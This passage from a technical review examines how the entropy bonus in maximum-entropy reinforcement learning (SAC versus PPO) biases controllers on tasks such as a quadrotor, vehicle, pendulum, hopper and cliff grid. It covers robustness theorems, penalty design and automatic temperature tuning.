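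Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results may also be relevant to attacks against systems trained on human feedback. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested an entropy bonus in such systems by training language models of three sizes to write summaries. At the highest learning rate, all three learned to exploit flaws in the reward model whatever the size of the bonus, whereas a penalty for drifting away from the original model kept training stable. This problem is separate from the bifurcation trap because their setup treats each summary as a single decision, so the model cannot favor a choice for leading to a later state with more freedom.

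### Six simulated tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five random seeds in the main comparison. PPO did better on the three tasks with the most demanding dynamics, and SAC did better on the other three.

| Task | Commands | What the controller has to do | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Steering and throttle | Follow a quarter circle at high speed | PPO |
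| Quadrotor | Four rotor speeds | Follow a simple path after a small disturbance | PPO |
| OpenCat | Eight leg joints | Keep a four-legged robot walking | PPO |
| Acrobot | Torque at the elbow | Swing a two-link arm upright and hold it there | SAC |
| Obstacle2D | A step in the plane | Get round a wall to a goal | SAC |
| Hopper | Three joint torques | Hop forward on one leg | SAC |

The vehicle model includes tyre slip and braking, and the vehicle starts where it must steer promptly to get onto the track. Both the vehicle and the quadrotor lose reward for their distance from a moving target. The vehicle also loses reward for straying from the path, and the quadrotor for tilting.

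Zhang and colleagues also tried the quadrotor with a simplified model in which the controller sets only the total thrust and the pitching torque. SAC quickly learned to fly this version, but it always failed when it had to set four separate rotor speeds, while PPO succeeded from the same starting point. By the rule above, going from two commands to four doubles the entropy involved. But the full model is also harder to balance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy.

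The entropy bonus helps in Obstacle2D, where the goal lies 3 units ahead of the start, behind a wall 2 units away that extends 2 units to either side. The reward is 500 for reaching the goal, −200 for hitting the wall, and otherwise the progress made towards the goal. A single long diagonal step gets past the wall. PPO learned to move to the space just in front of the wall, which earned it some reward for progress. As it got better at this, its Gaussian narrowed, so it stopped trying long steps and never found the way round. SAC kept its actions spread out and found the way round. On the acrobot, both algorithms swung the arm up, but PPO's randomness shrank too early and the arm kept falling again.

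On Obstacle2D and the acrobot, the entropy bonus helped by keeping SAC exploring during training. In the toy problem, the failure is in which actions the policy is most likely to take after training has converged. An engineer could in principle keep the benefit and avoid the harm by lowering the temperature late in training.

SAC's advantage on the hopper is less certain than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues report an average return of 3,484 for SAC, but Zhan and colleagues, also using five runs, measured 2,483 for SAC and 2,647 for PPO on a standard version of the task. Returns from two implementations of SAC can therefore differ by more than returns from SAC and PPO.

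### Soft and plain values at a critical state

PPO could have beaten SAC for reasons other than entropy. To look for the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained extra critics alongside SAC's usual ones. The usual critics learned soft values, and the extra critics learned plain values. SAC updated its policy using only the soft values, so the plain critics were used only for measurement. Both sets evaluated the same policy on the same stored experience, so apart from estimation errors, their values differ only by the future entropy bonus.

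They then picked a critical state in the vehicle task, just as the vehicle was about to run wide, and plotted both values over all combinations of steering and throttle. The soft values were high across a broad region, and SAC's policy fell within it, steering left and continuing forward, which took the vehicle further off the track. The plain values were high only in a small region, where the vehicle would brake and steer back, as PPO had learned to do.

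The quadrotor plots looked similar. At a state where the aircraft had dropped below its path, SAC applied too little thrust to counter gravity. The plain values favoured a different combination of rotor speeds, and PPO gave more thrust to the rear rotor and flew back towards the path.

This is the paper's best evidence that objective bias occurs outside the toy problem, because the comparison holds the algorithm, the data and the policy fixed. However, it covers only a few chosen states. The plain critics also estimate an action's value assuming that SAC's own random policy chooses every later action, and the best action under that assumption may not be the best for a precise controller. The evidence is stronger because PPO, which was trained separately, chose much the same actions.

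Yu, Zhang and Xu had already given a similar warning in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022). They removed parts of SAC one at a time and concluded that designers should be cautious about adding entropy to the value estimates, because it can obscure the task reward.

In the hopper task, the same kind of distortion helped. At one point in training, SAC leaned the robot far forward, although the plain values were higher for a more stable pose. The risky lean led to faster hopping later. A plain value learned halfway through training estimates the return the current policy would get after taking an action, and a better policy may get a higher return from the same action.

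### Removing the future bonus where it misleads

If inflated soft values cause the failures, replacing them with plain values should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a variant called SAC-AdaEnt. For each state in a training batch, it samples several actions from the current policy and calculates how similar their soft values are to their plain values. If they are similar enough, SAC-AdaEnt updates the policy from the soft values as usual. Otherwise, it uses the plain values for that state.

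Even when SAC-AdaEnt uses plain values, the policy loses only the bonus for being random later and still gets one for being random in the present state. In the toy problem at α = 1, an exact policy of this kind would choose the good state 88% of the time instead of 43%. It would still choose the bad state 12% of the time, but its mode policy would be correct.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with SAC's automatic temperature adjustment and repeated the test with soft Q-learning, an older MaxEnt algorithm. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

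| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

Automatic temperature adjustment helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, and it did not beat PPO on any of the three tasks where SAC had failed. It uses one temperature and one target entropy for all states, and the target is usually minus the number of commands. With four rotors, the target is −4, or an average of −1 per rotor, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. That average may suit most of the flight but allow far too much randomness when the aircraft starts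 to tip over. Other methods limit the entropy bonus differently, for example by giving the policy an entropy budget for the whole trajectory.

SAC-AdaEnt raised the average return on both tasks where SAC failed and cut the quadrotor's shortfall by almost half. It also kept most of SAC's performance where SAC was already good, scoring 501.5 on Obstacle2D against SAC's 502.0, and −36 on the acrobot against SAC's −45.

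These improvements are less certain than they look from the averages. If the standard deviations come from five runs, the gain is about 1.5 standard errors on the vehicle and about 2 on the quadrotor, so neither would be convincing alone. But all four comparisons on these two tasks, across two algorithms, differ in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

SAC-AdaEnt also uses a crude similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of values, and a large shared offset hides disagreement between them. If the soft values of two actions are −100 and −102 and the plain values are −102 and −100, the lists rank the actions in opposite orders, yet their similarity is 0.9998. On tasks with large negative returns, the method therefore depends heavily on where the designer sets the threshold. Zhang and colleagues do not propose SAC-AdaEnt for practical use,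 because comparing the two value functions requires good estimates over the whole range of actions in each state, which they consider unrealistic when there are many commands.

### How much of the failure is due to entropy

SAC and PPO differ in much more than the entropy bonus, including how they use past experience and estimate values, and in these experiments they also had different learning rates and activation functions. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is closer to SAC because it also learns from stored experience, but it trains a deterministic policy with no entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPG on all six tasks and plotted its learning curves, but they drew no conclusion about entropy from them. A more direct test would be to train SAC on the quadrotor at progressively lower temperatures, down to nearly zero. If the bonus causes the failure, the controller should start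 to succeed as the temperature falls.

Later work on legged robots shows that other faults can easily look like a weakness of MaxEnt learning. SAC failed in simulators that run thousands of robots at once, where PPO worked well. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) traced the failure to overlooked details in the tasks and the code. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) then got SAC to match PPO on seven robots walking over rough ground, keeping the entropy bonus and using reward functions that other researchers had designed for PPO.

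Sabatini and colleagues made four changes to SAC training. The simulator's range of joint commands was often far wider than the robot needed, and SAC spread its first actions over all of it, so they took the limits from the robot's actual joints. They started training with a standard deviation of 0.15, because a value of 1 made the first actions almost uniform. When training the critics, they stopped treating an episode that reached its time limit as if the robot had fallen. They also calculated value targets from five steps of reward instead of one, so that a stumble affected the value estimates of earlier states sooner. With these changes, SAC matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids, but it took more computing time and its results varied more between runs.

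The project page for *Bridging the Gap* attributes SAC's earlier losses to "a handful of fixable bugs". This especially weakens the evidence from OpenCat, because it is the only one of the six tasks that involves a four-legged robot, and Zhang and colleagues report neither value plots nor a SAC-AdaEnt run for it.

The vehicle and quadrotor results are more convincing because Zhang and colleagues changed the entropy term within a single algorithm and the returns improved. These results are compatible with those of Sabatini and colleagues, who started with a temperature of 0.001, let SAC adjust it, and used a walking robot, which can recover from many small errors. They showed that SAC can control demanding machines, but not that its objective is unbiased where few actions work. They call it an open question when entropy-driven exploration helps and when it hurts.

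Another quadcopter study seems at first to contradict the quadrotor result. In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025) trained SAC to bring a simulated aircraft to a fixed hovering point by setting its four rotor speeds directly. A conference had accepted the paper in 2024, so it is not a reply to Zhang and colleagues. They compared SAC with TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and tested both trained controllers without noise. Both hovered accurately when started within the training region, which extended 0.5 metres to each side. From 0.8 metres out, the TD3 controller crashed almost at once, while the SAC controller recovered from 1.5 metres out.

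When Mahran and colleagues enlarged the training region, TD3 learned the task and then gradually lost the skill. SAC with a fixed temperature scored poorly, and SAC with automatic temperature adjustment did best. Automatic adjustment helped on this quadcopter but hurt on the one in Zhang and colleagues' study. The studies used different tasks, and hovering at a point is easier than chasing a moving target. They also used different rewards. Mahran and colleagues' reward includes the term 1/(7d), where d is the distance to the target, so it grows without limit as the aircraft gets closer. In the smaller region, SAC scored about 2.75 million per episode and TD3 about 175,000. Over a full episode of 502 steps, those scores correspond to steady errors of about 0.03 and 0.4 millimetres, a difference that hardly matters for safety. The recoveries from unfamiliar starting points are more informative,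 although the study shows only a few.

Changing what the controller commands may also help. In *Reinforcement Learning Position Control of a Quadrotor Using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)* (2025), SAC sets the direction and strength of the total thrust instead of the individual rotor speeds. This controller learned faster than one that set rotor speeds directly, and it followed several paths without deviating. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that SAC could fly their simplified quadrotor. A random change in one rotor's speed tips the aircraft, while a random change in the requested thrust mostly moves it a little off course. If another controller balances the aircraft, more of the learned controller's commands are safe, and it would gain less entropy by letting the aircraft fall.

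## Cliff, pendulum and hopper: entropy as protection against disturbances

On the quadrotor, the entropy bonus favoured states with more room for random action, and in those states the aircraft was already falling out of control. The same preference helps when the states with more room are also the safer ones. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that MaxEnt training protects a policy's return against some changes in the reward and the dynamics. The result from Massiani and colleagues is closer to what a safety engineer needs, because their controllers keep further from the failure set as the training temperature rises, even when they run without their own noise.

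### Protection against a changed reward

Robust reinforcement learning evaluates a policy under the worst permitted change from its training conditions. This is usually modeled as a game in which the designer commits to a policy, and then an imaginary adversary picks the most damaging reward function or dynamics from a permitted set. The policy's score is its return under that choice. Methods that solve this game directly often train a second learner to play the adversary.

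Eysenbach and Levine's first theorem shows that MaxEnt training already solves one such game without a second learner. For every policy, the MaxEnt objective equals the lowest return that the adversary can force by changing the reward within a certain set. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result with a temperature α and a budget ε for the adversary, which shifts the worst-case return by a constant. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a. For a single decision, the permitted changes satisfy

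α ln( average over actions of exp(Δ(a)/α) ) ≤ ε.

With many states, the limit applies to the left side averaged over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few of them.

Suppose a controller chooses once between two actions worth 2 and 1, with α = 1 and ε = 0. The adversary can then lower one reward only by raising the other. If a policy always takes the better action, the adversary can lower that action's reward by almost ln 2 = 0.69, to 1.31, by making the unused action very attractive. The MaxEnt policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary does the most damage to it by making both actions worth 1.62, so the policy earns at least 1.62 on average for every reward function in the set. However, when the rewards are unchanged, it earns 1.73 on average instead of 2.

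The adversary's permitted set of rewards grows with the temperature α. Near α = 0, the adversary cannot lower any reward by more than ε. At very high temperatures, only the average reduction has to stay within ε, so the adversary can cut one action's reward heavily if it raises others. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine use a different baseline, for which a higher temperature shrinks the set. That set contains only rewards at least as high as the original ones, and the required increase grows with α.

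### Protection against changed dynamics

A worn tyre or a heavier load changes the dynamics and leaves the reward alone. Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem covers such changes, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case result, and it requires training on a different reward function. For an episode of T steps and a positive reward r, the policy has to train on the pessimistic reward

r̄ = (1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(next state | s, a).

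The bound, at α = 1, is then

worst-case MaxEnt objective with reward r ≥ exp( MaxEnt objective with reward r̄ in training + ln T ).

The logarithm makes the policy risk-averse. Cutting a reward from 1 to 0.01 lowers its logarithm by 4.6, so rewards near zero are penalized heavily. The second term rewards the policy for entering states where the next state is hard to predict, which should make the policy harder for the adversary to exploit. Computing that term requires a model of the dynamics, unless the system is equally noisy everywhere, which makes the term constant. Eysenbach and Levine state that MaxEnt training is not robust in this sense for the reward function it trains on.

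The adversary can choose any dynamics close enough to the original by the measure

Σ ln ∬ p(s′|s, a) / p̃(s′|s, a) da ds′,

where p is the original transition probability, p̃ is the adversary's, and the sum runs over the states of an episode. The measure becomes large if the adversary makes a common transition rare. Its average over episodes has to stay below a limit, which for discrete actions is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. Raising the temperature therefore widens the guarantee.

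The set leaves out some changes that matter to engineers. Eysenbach and Levine analyze a system with Gaussian noise in which the adversary shifts the next state and raises the noise's standard deviation from 1 to √2. They note that the measure would be infinite if the adversary kept the variance the same. The guarantee in this example would therefore not cover a steady crosswind that pushes a vehicle sideways without making its motion noisier.

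Ashlag and colleagues prove that reward plus entropy can in general only bound the worst-case return over a set of dynamics, not equal it. If every action earns the same reward everywhere, changing the dynamics cannot alter the return, but the entropy bonus remains. They also show that entropy can hurt a designer who cares about the average return in the worst few per cent of episodes. For any temperature and any gap, they construct a task in which the MaxEnt policy falls short of the ordinary optimal policy by that gap on this measure, because entropy does not favour predictable outcomes.

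### Obstacles, shifted targets and noisy sensors

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments mostly use the ordinary task reward, so they test MaxEnt training as engineers use it more than they test the second theorem. In one experiment, a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal. Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC with the same code at α = 0.01 and α = 0.00001, and added an obstacle made of three small blocks only at test time. Over 100 episodes, the policy trained with almost no entropy bonus nearly always hit the obstacle, while the MaxEnt policy often pushed the puck around it.

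In a second task the arm had to put a peg in a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the MaxEnt policy worked, and beyond that neither did. When Eysenbach and Levine knocked the puck sideways 20 steps into an episode, only the policy with the largest temperature handled the bigger knocks. They also changed the masses of simulated robots after training, and found that MaxEnt training with a large temperature was at least competitive with two methods designed for robustness.

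Adding noise to an ordinary policy worked less well than using a MaxEnt policy. In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, the MaxEnt policy moved precisely near those regions and more randomly later, where it often got around a new obstacle. A deterministic policy with constant Gaussian noise could get around the obstacle too, but the noise also pushed it into the penalized regions.

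Much of this robustness comes from execution noise. The MaxEnt policy pushes the puck along many routes, and some of them miss the obstacle. That is useful for an arm that can try again, but succeeding often is not enough if hitting the obstacle wrecks the machine. Taking the policy's mode instead of sampling from it would leave only one route.

The obstacle result depends on the size of the obstacle and probably on the training method. Ashlag and colleagues repeated the pushing test with a wall across the best route, using 25 training runs and 200 test episodes per policy. An entropy bonus on actions helped little, because the policy spread its randomness around a single main route. A bonus for visiting a wide range of states worked much better. In a grid maze, the action bonus did slightly better than the state bonus against small scattered obstacles, and much worse against a large wall.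 They allowed each bonus to reduce performance on the original task by at most 5%, and trained the pushing policies with PPO, whose usual entropy bonus does not enter the value estimates as SAC's does. The test may therefore understate what full MaxEnt training can do.

A larger entropy bonus does not always make a controller more robust. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on PPO controllers for two chaotic systems, Lorenz and KS, with ten trained models at each of five entropy weights. Raising the weight to an intermediate value made the controllers less sensitive to noisy observations on both systems. Raising it further reduced sensitivity again on Lorenz but increased it on KS.

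### A robust return can hide more failures

These results all concern the return or the task's success, but the return can stay high while a machine becomes less safe. Suppose a vehicle earns 1 per step over runs of 1,000 steps, and 5% of runs end halfway in a crash. Its average return is 975. If a disturbance doubles the crash rate to 10%, the average return falls only to 950, a loss of less than 3% by the measure used in robust reinforcement learning.

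Massiani and colleagues therefore ask instead whether the controller still stays out of the failure set when something disturbs its actions more than in training. They start from the fact that a safe policy's entropy in each state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions. The MaxEnt objective adds up entropy over the whole future, so a safe policy can earn a larger entropy bonus by avoiding states with few viable actions.

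The effect spreads to neighbouring states and fades with distance. If a state has few viable actions, moving towards it becomes less attractive. This leaves the policy fewer useful choices in the neighbouring states, so they become less attractive too. The policy still keeps some actions that lead towards a constrained state, because ruling out actions also reduces entropy.

Massiani and colleagues measure robustness by the entropy that the policy itself collects over the long run. Counting the viable actions in each state along the way would be a poor substitute, because a state might offer several viable actions of which all but one lead to a dead end with very few choices left. That state would have a high count, but a policy that avoids the dead ends earns little entropy there.

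They prove that this quantity never falls as the temperature rises, and the proof is short. Take two temperatures α < β, and let G and S be the expected return and the total entropy of the best safe policy at each. Since each policy is the best at its own temperature,

G_α + αS_α ≥ G_β + αS_β and G_β + βS_β ≥ G_α + βS_α.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β − α)(S_β − S_α) ≥ 0, so S_β ≥ S_α. The first inequality then implies that the return cannot rise. At very high temperatures, the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.

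The proof concerns the entropy of the random policy. Massiani and colleagues also claim that the mode of such a policy withstands disturbances better, but they support this with experiments and leave a formal proof to later work.

### The fenced cliff

The first example is a five-by-five grid. The controller starts in the bottom left corner, the three cells to its right are a cliff, and the right-hand column is the target. The controller can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer border leaves it where it is. Every move outside the target carries a penalty of 1. Once in the target, the controller stays there whatever it does and keeps collecting the full entropy bonus. A fence removes any action that would lead over the cliff, so a cell beside the cliff allows three actions instead of four.

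The shortest route goes up one cell and then right four times, through three cells directly above the cliff. A route one row higher takes six moves instead of five. The maximum entropy is ln 3 = 1.10 in each of the three cells above the cliff and ln 4 = 1.39 elsewhere, a difference of 0.29. The shortest route therefore loses up to 0.86α in entropy bonus but saves one move, so we can roughly estimate that the policy switches to the higher route at a temperature α of about 1.2.

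In the exact solution, with the discount factor of 0.95 that Massiani and colleagues used, the most likely path moves away from the cliff at a much higher α than the rough estimate. At α = 1, it still runs along the cliff. At α = 4, the two routes are almost tied, and at α = 8 the most likely path runs one row higher. The rough estimate is too low because a policy heading for the target already favours some actions, so losing one it would seldom have taken reduces its entropy only slightly.

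Without the fence, staying one row farther from the cliff makes falls much rarer. Suppose the controller runs its mode policy, but a disturbance replaces 1% of its moves with a step down. On the route beside the cliff, it falls in about 3% of attempts. On the route one row higher, it falls in less than 0.1%, because a single disturbance only moves it to the row beside the cliff.

Keeping this distance hurts the random policy's performance more than the mode's. In the last cell before the target on its most likely path, the random policy steps into the target 87% of the time at α = 1 but only 45% at α = 8. If entropy is the only objective, even the mode can fail at the task. From the left side of the grid, it heads for the top left corner because the entropy available at the target doesn't make up for the low-entropy cells on the way.

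In the old cliff example, a designer can get the safer route without entropy by making the learner account for its own mistakes. Massiani and colleagues note that SARSA, an older algorithm that learns the value of the noisy policy it is running, also keeps away from the edge. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best deterministic policy, takes a route right beside it.

### Penalties that keep up with the temperature

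On a real machine, a controller can't be restricted to viable actions, because nobody has a list of them for every state. The usual substitute is to penalize entering the failure set. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that, without an entropy bonus, some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe, and that raising it further does not harm optimality.

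With an entropy bonus, the random policy gives every action a probability above zero, so no finite penalty makes it fully safe. The 2025 paper proves that, for any small probability δ, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unviable action at or below δ in every state from which the controller can still avoid failure. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as desired to the one with the fence. When δ is small enough, the most likely action in each of those states is viable, so a large enough finite penalty does make the mode policy safe. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and an exact solution.

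The penalty has to grow with the temperature α to keep the probability of a fall from rising. Suppose that in a cell beside the unfenced cliff, three moves have equal soft values and the fourth, which leads over the edge, has a soft value lower by the penalty p. The random policy falls with probability e^(−p/α) / (3 + e^(−p/α)).

| Temperature α | Chance of falling per visit, p = 15 | Chance of falling per visit, p = 100 | Penalty needed for one in a million |
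|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | practically 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.78% | practically 0 | 51 |
| 8 | 4.9% | 0.00012% | 102 |
| 30 | 17% | 1.2% | 382 |

As α rises, any fixed penalty has less effect, and the chance of falling approaches one in four. To hold the risk constant, the designer has to raise the penalty in proportion to α. The threshold in the general proof has the same form, a constant plus a term proportional to α. It also rises with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing the tolerated probability by a factor of 1,000 adds only about 6.9α to the penalty in this example.

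The mode policy is safe throughout the table because falling is always the worst of the four moves. In a full problem, falling can be the better move if the penalty for it is too small. In Massiani and colleagues' unfenced grid, a controller that falls off the cliff stays at the bottom, where it can take any of the four actions and loses no more reward for moving. Apart from the penalty, the bottom of the cliff is as good as the target and easier to reach.

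Many simulators end the episode at a failure. This adds a penalty because the controller stops collecting entropy, and the penalty automatically grows with the temperature α. In a grid with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the lost entropy is worth up to 26α. But this penalty depends on the entropy being positive. With continuous actions, a precise policy can have negative entropy, which lowers the objective at each step. Ending the episode avoids these reductions, so an early failure can score higher than continuing unless the rewards for continuing are large enough.

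Discounting also weakens a penalty that arrives late. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 20 steps between the fatal mistake and the failure, the penalty has to be about 2.8 times as large to compensate, and with 100 steps about 170 times. The designer can reduce this effect by penalising the controller as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, if that can be detected. Using an enormous penalty instead can cause numerical problems when neural networks learn the values.

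### A pendulum that leans towards danger

Massiani and colleagues then trained SAC on two standard simulated machines at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1, with 25 training runs at each. The only disturbance during training was the policy's own randomness. They tested the mode policy by adding a random disturbance, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, to every action. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes, and an episode counted as a success if the machine stayed out of the failure set.

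The first machine is a pendulum that starts upright and is driven by a motor. The reward encourages a lean of 40°, and a lean of 90° is a failure with a penalty of 90. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum at 40°. With the simulator's standard settings, its maximum torque of 2 can hold a lean of at most about 24°. The closer the controller brings the pendulum to 24°, the more reward it gets and the less torque it has left to counter disturbances.

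All the policies leaned towards the target, but those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright. They earned lower returns but withstood much stronger disturbances. The table shows the average share of successful episodes.

| Training temperature α | Disturbance up to 1.0 | Disturbance up to 1.6 | Disturbance up to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20% | 0% |
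| 0.4 | 100% | 76% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% |

Without a disturbance, every policy succeeded every time, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between them. A disturbance of 2.0 is as strong as the motor. The small drop from α = 0.9 to α = 1 comes with much more variation between training runs, so it may reflect a few poorly trained policies.

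Since the test removed the policy's own noise, the protection must come from objective bias, here a learned preference for a different angle.

The experiment favours entropy because the reward pulls the pendulum towards danger, so anything that weakens the reward's influence makes the controller safer. The experiment also does not establish why entropy helps. SAC learns the values of its own random policy, and random torques are more likely to tip over a leaning pendulum than an upright one. The controller may be preserving its future choice of actions, as Massiani and colleagues propose, or compensating for the randomness of its own actions, as SARSA does. Comparing SAC with a deterministic algorithm trained under added action noise could help distinguish these explanations, but Massiani and colleagues tested no algorithm other than SAC and no temperature below 0.1.

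### A hopper that may stand still

The second machine, the one-legged hopper, fails when it leaves the simulator's predefined range of healthy postures. Massiani and colleagues give the penalty for failure as 500 in their task description and as 300 in their list of settings. The hopper's commands run from −1 to 1, so a disturbance of 1.0 is again as large as the strongest command.

| Training temperature α | No disturbance | Disturbance up to 0.5 | Disturbance up to 1.0 |
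|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 67% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 73% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The standard deviation of results between training runs was as high as about 40 percentage points, but the improvement from α = 0.1 to α = 0.8 at a disturbance of 0.5 is far too large to be chance. At α = 1, the hopper failed in 11% of episodes even without a disturbance, which Massiani and colleagues attribute to poor solutions found during learning.

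The more robust hoppers moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some training runs produced a hopper that stood still. It collected the reward for a healthy posture at every step without the risk of jumping. Massiani and colleagues call this arguably the most robust behaviour and count it as a success. Their success rates for high temperatures therefore include both controllers that hop safely and controllers that do not perform the task, and the paper does not report the two separately.

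Some machines can respond to danger by standing still. A delivery robot can stop in bad weather, though this inconveniences its owner, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. An engineer who chooses a temperature from success rates alone could select a controller that never finishes its job, so the test must also measure task completion.

### A narrow path to danger or to success

These results and the quadrotor failures follow from the same preference for states where many actions are acceptable. On the cliff and the pendulum, the states with few acceptable actions lie next to the failure set, and the controller can avoid them and still do the task, only more slowly or less exactly. In Zhang and colleagues' quadrotor task, the aircraft can stay on course only within a narrow set of rotor speeds, and it cannot recover from the states where more actions are acceptable.

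The penalty for failure also differs between the two studies. Massiani and colleagues use large penalties and, on the pendulum and the hopper, also end the episode when the controller fails. In the toy problem with one narrow window, the bad state carries a penalty of only 1 and leaves the controller free to act at random. If the designer treated it as a failure, the theorem on penalties would apply. At α = 1, an extra penalty of more than 0.30 would move the mode back to the good state, and an extra penalty of 5 would cut the random policy's chance of choosing the bad state from 57% to less than 1%.

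But a penalty doesn't widen the window. The controller still has to learn a precise action there, and a high temperature makes that harder. A large penalty may also drive the controller to a third option that is safe but useless, if one exists, as happened with the hopper. The designer also has to recognise failure early, because a quadrotor that can no longer be saved may keep flying and collecting entropy reward for some time before it hits anything.

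Before choosing a temperature, an engineer can therefore ask where the machine would go if its only objective were to keep as many actions available as possible. The pendulum would go upright, and a vehicle beside a drop would move to the middle of the road. Entropy is likely to help if the machine is safe in that state and can still work. If the machine would spin or skid instead, the engineer needs a strong penalty or a low temperature.

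A common practice is to start training at a high temperature to encourage exploration and lower it towards the end. Zhang and colleagues' toy problem supports this, because the preference for the bad state disappears at a low temperature. Massiani and colleagues advise against it where robustness matters, because at a temperature near zero the best policy follows the edge of the cliff and leans the pendulum as far as the motor can hold it. Even if exploration is no longer needed by then, lowering the temperature removes the safety margin that the higher temperature produced.

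## Soft actor-critic: limiting how much entropy the objective rewards

Massiani and colleagues kept the temperature fixed while each pendulum and hopper learned. Current versions of SAC usually adjust it during training, and researchers have proposed several other ways to restrain the entropy bonus. They differ in which part of the algorithm they change, because SAC uses entropy twice. When it updates the policy, it maximises, in each stored state s,

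E[Q(s, a)] + αH(π(·|s)).

When it updates the critics, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ( Q(s′, a′) + αH(π(·|s′)) ).

The entropy term in the policy update spreads probability across the actions in state s, regardless of where they lead. The entropy term in the critic update raises an action's value according to how random the policy can be in the next state, and it causes most of the objective bias. Lowering the temperature α weakens both terms, but a designer can also change only the critic update.

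### Tuning the temperature to a target

The right temperature depends on the reward scale and changes as the policy improves, so *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* has the designer choose an entropy instead. The algorithm maximises the return on the condition that the policy's average entropy over the visited states reaches a target H̄. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used the method for a walking robot, derives the temperature as the Lagrange multiplier of this condition, which is the price of falling short of it. Each training step changes α slightly so as to reduce

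α × (average entropy − H̄).

The temperature α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. In practice, the target works more like a setpoint than the lower bound on entropy that *SACn* (2025) describes, because the algorithm also lowers α when entropy is above the target.

The usual entropy target is −1 per command. For a command that ranges from −1 to 1, a Gaussian with σ = 0.089 has this entropy, as does an even spread over 18% of the range.

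These figures ignore the squashing function that SAC normally uses to keep commands within range. The function compresses noise near the ends of the range, so with the same small amount of noise before squashing, a command of 0.9 has 1.66 less entropy than a command of 0. The bonus therefore also rewards moderate commands more than extreme ones, which is undesirable in a machine that may need to brake as hard as it can.

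The automatic rule adjusts the temperature α gradually. Yu and colleagues report that the official SAC code starts at α = 1 and suggests a learning rate of 0.0003. If each update changes ln α by at most about that much, α needs some 7,700 updates to fall to 0.1. Until then, the controller learns under a much larger entropy bonus. The rule also reacts only to entropy and doesn't measure how much the remaining noise worsens performance, whereas the falling schedule for linear systems comes with a bound on total regret.

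### One average for critical and harmless states

Automatic tuning fixes only the average entropy over states, although Zhan and colleagues criticise it for demanding the same randomness in every situation. The two requirements are easily confused. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) states the entropy condition for every time step, but then tunes a single temperature on the average over states. Under a single temperature, a policy is automatically more precise where errors reduce the expected return more.

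But precision in one state then depends on how much time the machine spends in others. Suppose a vehicle has one steering command and an entropy target of −1, and its value falls 100 times as sharply with a steering error in narrow passages as on the open road. As in the linear problem, the noise variance is α divided by this sharpness, so σ in the passages is always a tenth of σ on the road.

| Share of time in passages | σ on the open road | σ in the passages | Chance that a command in a passage is off by more than 0.05 |
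|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.112 | 0.011 | 0.0008% |
| 25% | 0.158 | 0.016 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.281 | 0.028 | 7.6% |

The passages are the same in every row, but the vehicle meets them more often from one row to the next. This lowers the average entropy, so the algorithm raises the temperature, which is 6.3 times as high in the last row as in the first. A controller on a harder route therefore becomes noisier where it has to be accurate. The bias in its objective also grows, because the higher temperature applies to the critics too.

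A lower target would make the passages safe again, but it would also cut exploration on the open road.

### Floors on entropy and temperature

An entropy target can also be impossible to meet safely. In the good state of Zhang and colleagues' toy problem, only a tenth of the command range works, so a policy that stays inside that window has an entropy of at most −1.61. Any policy with an entropy of −1 in that state must put at least 11.5% of its probability outside the window.

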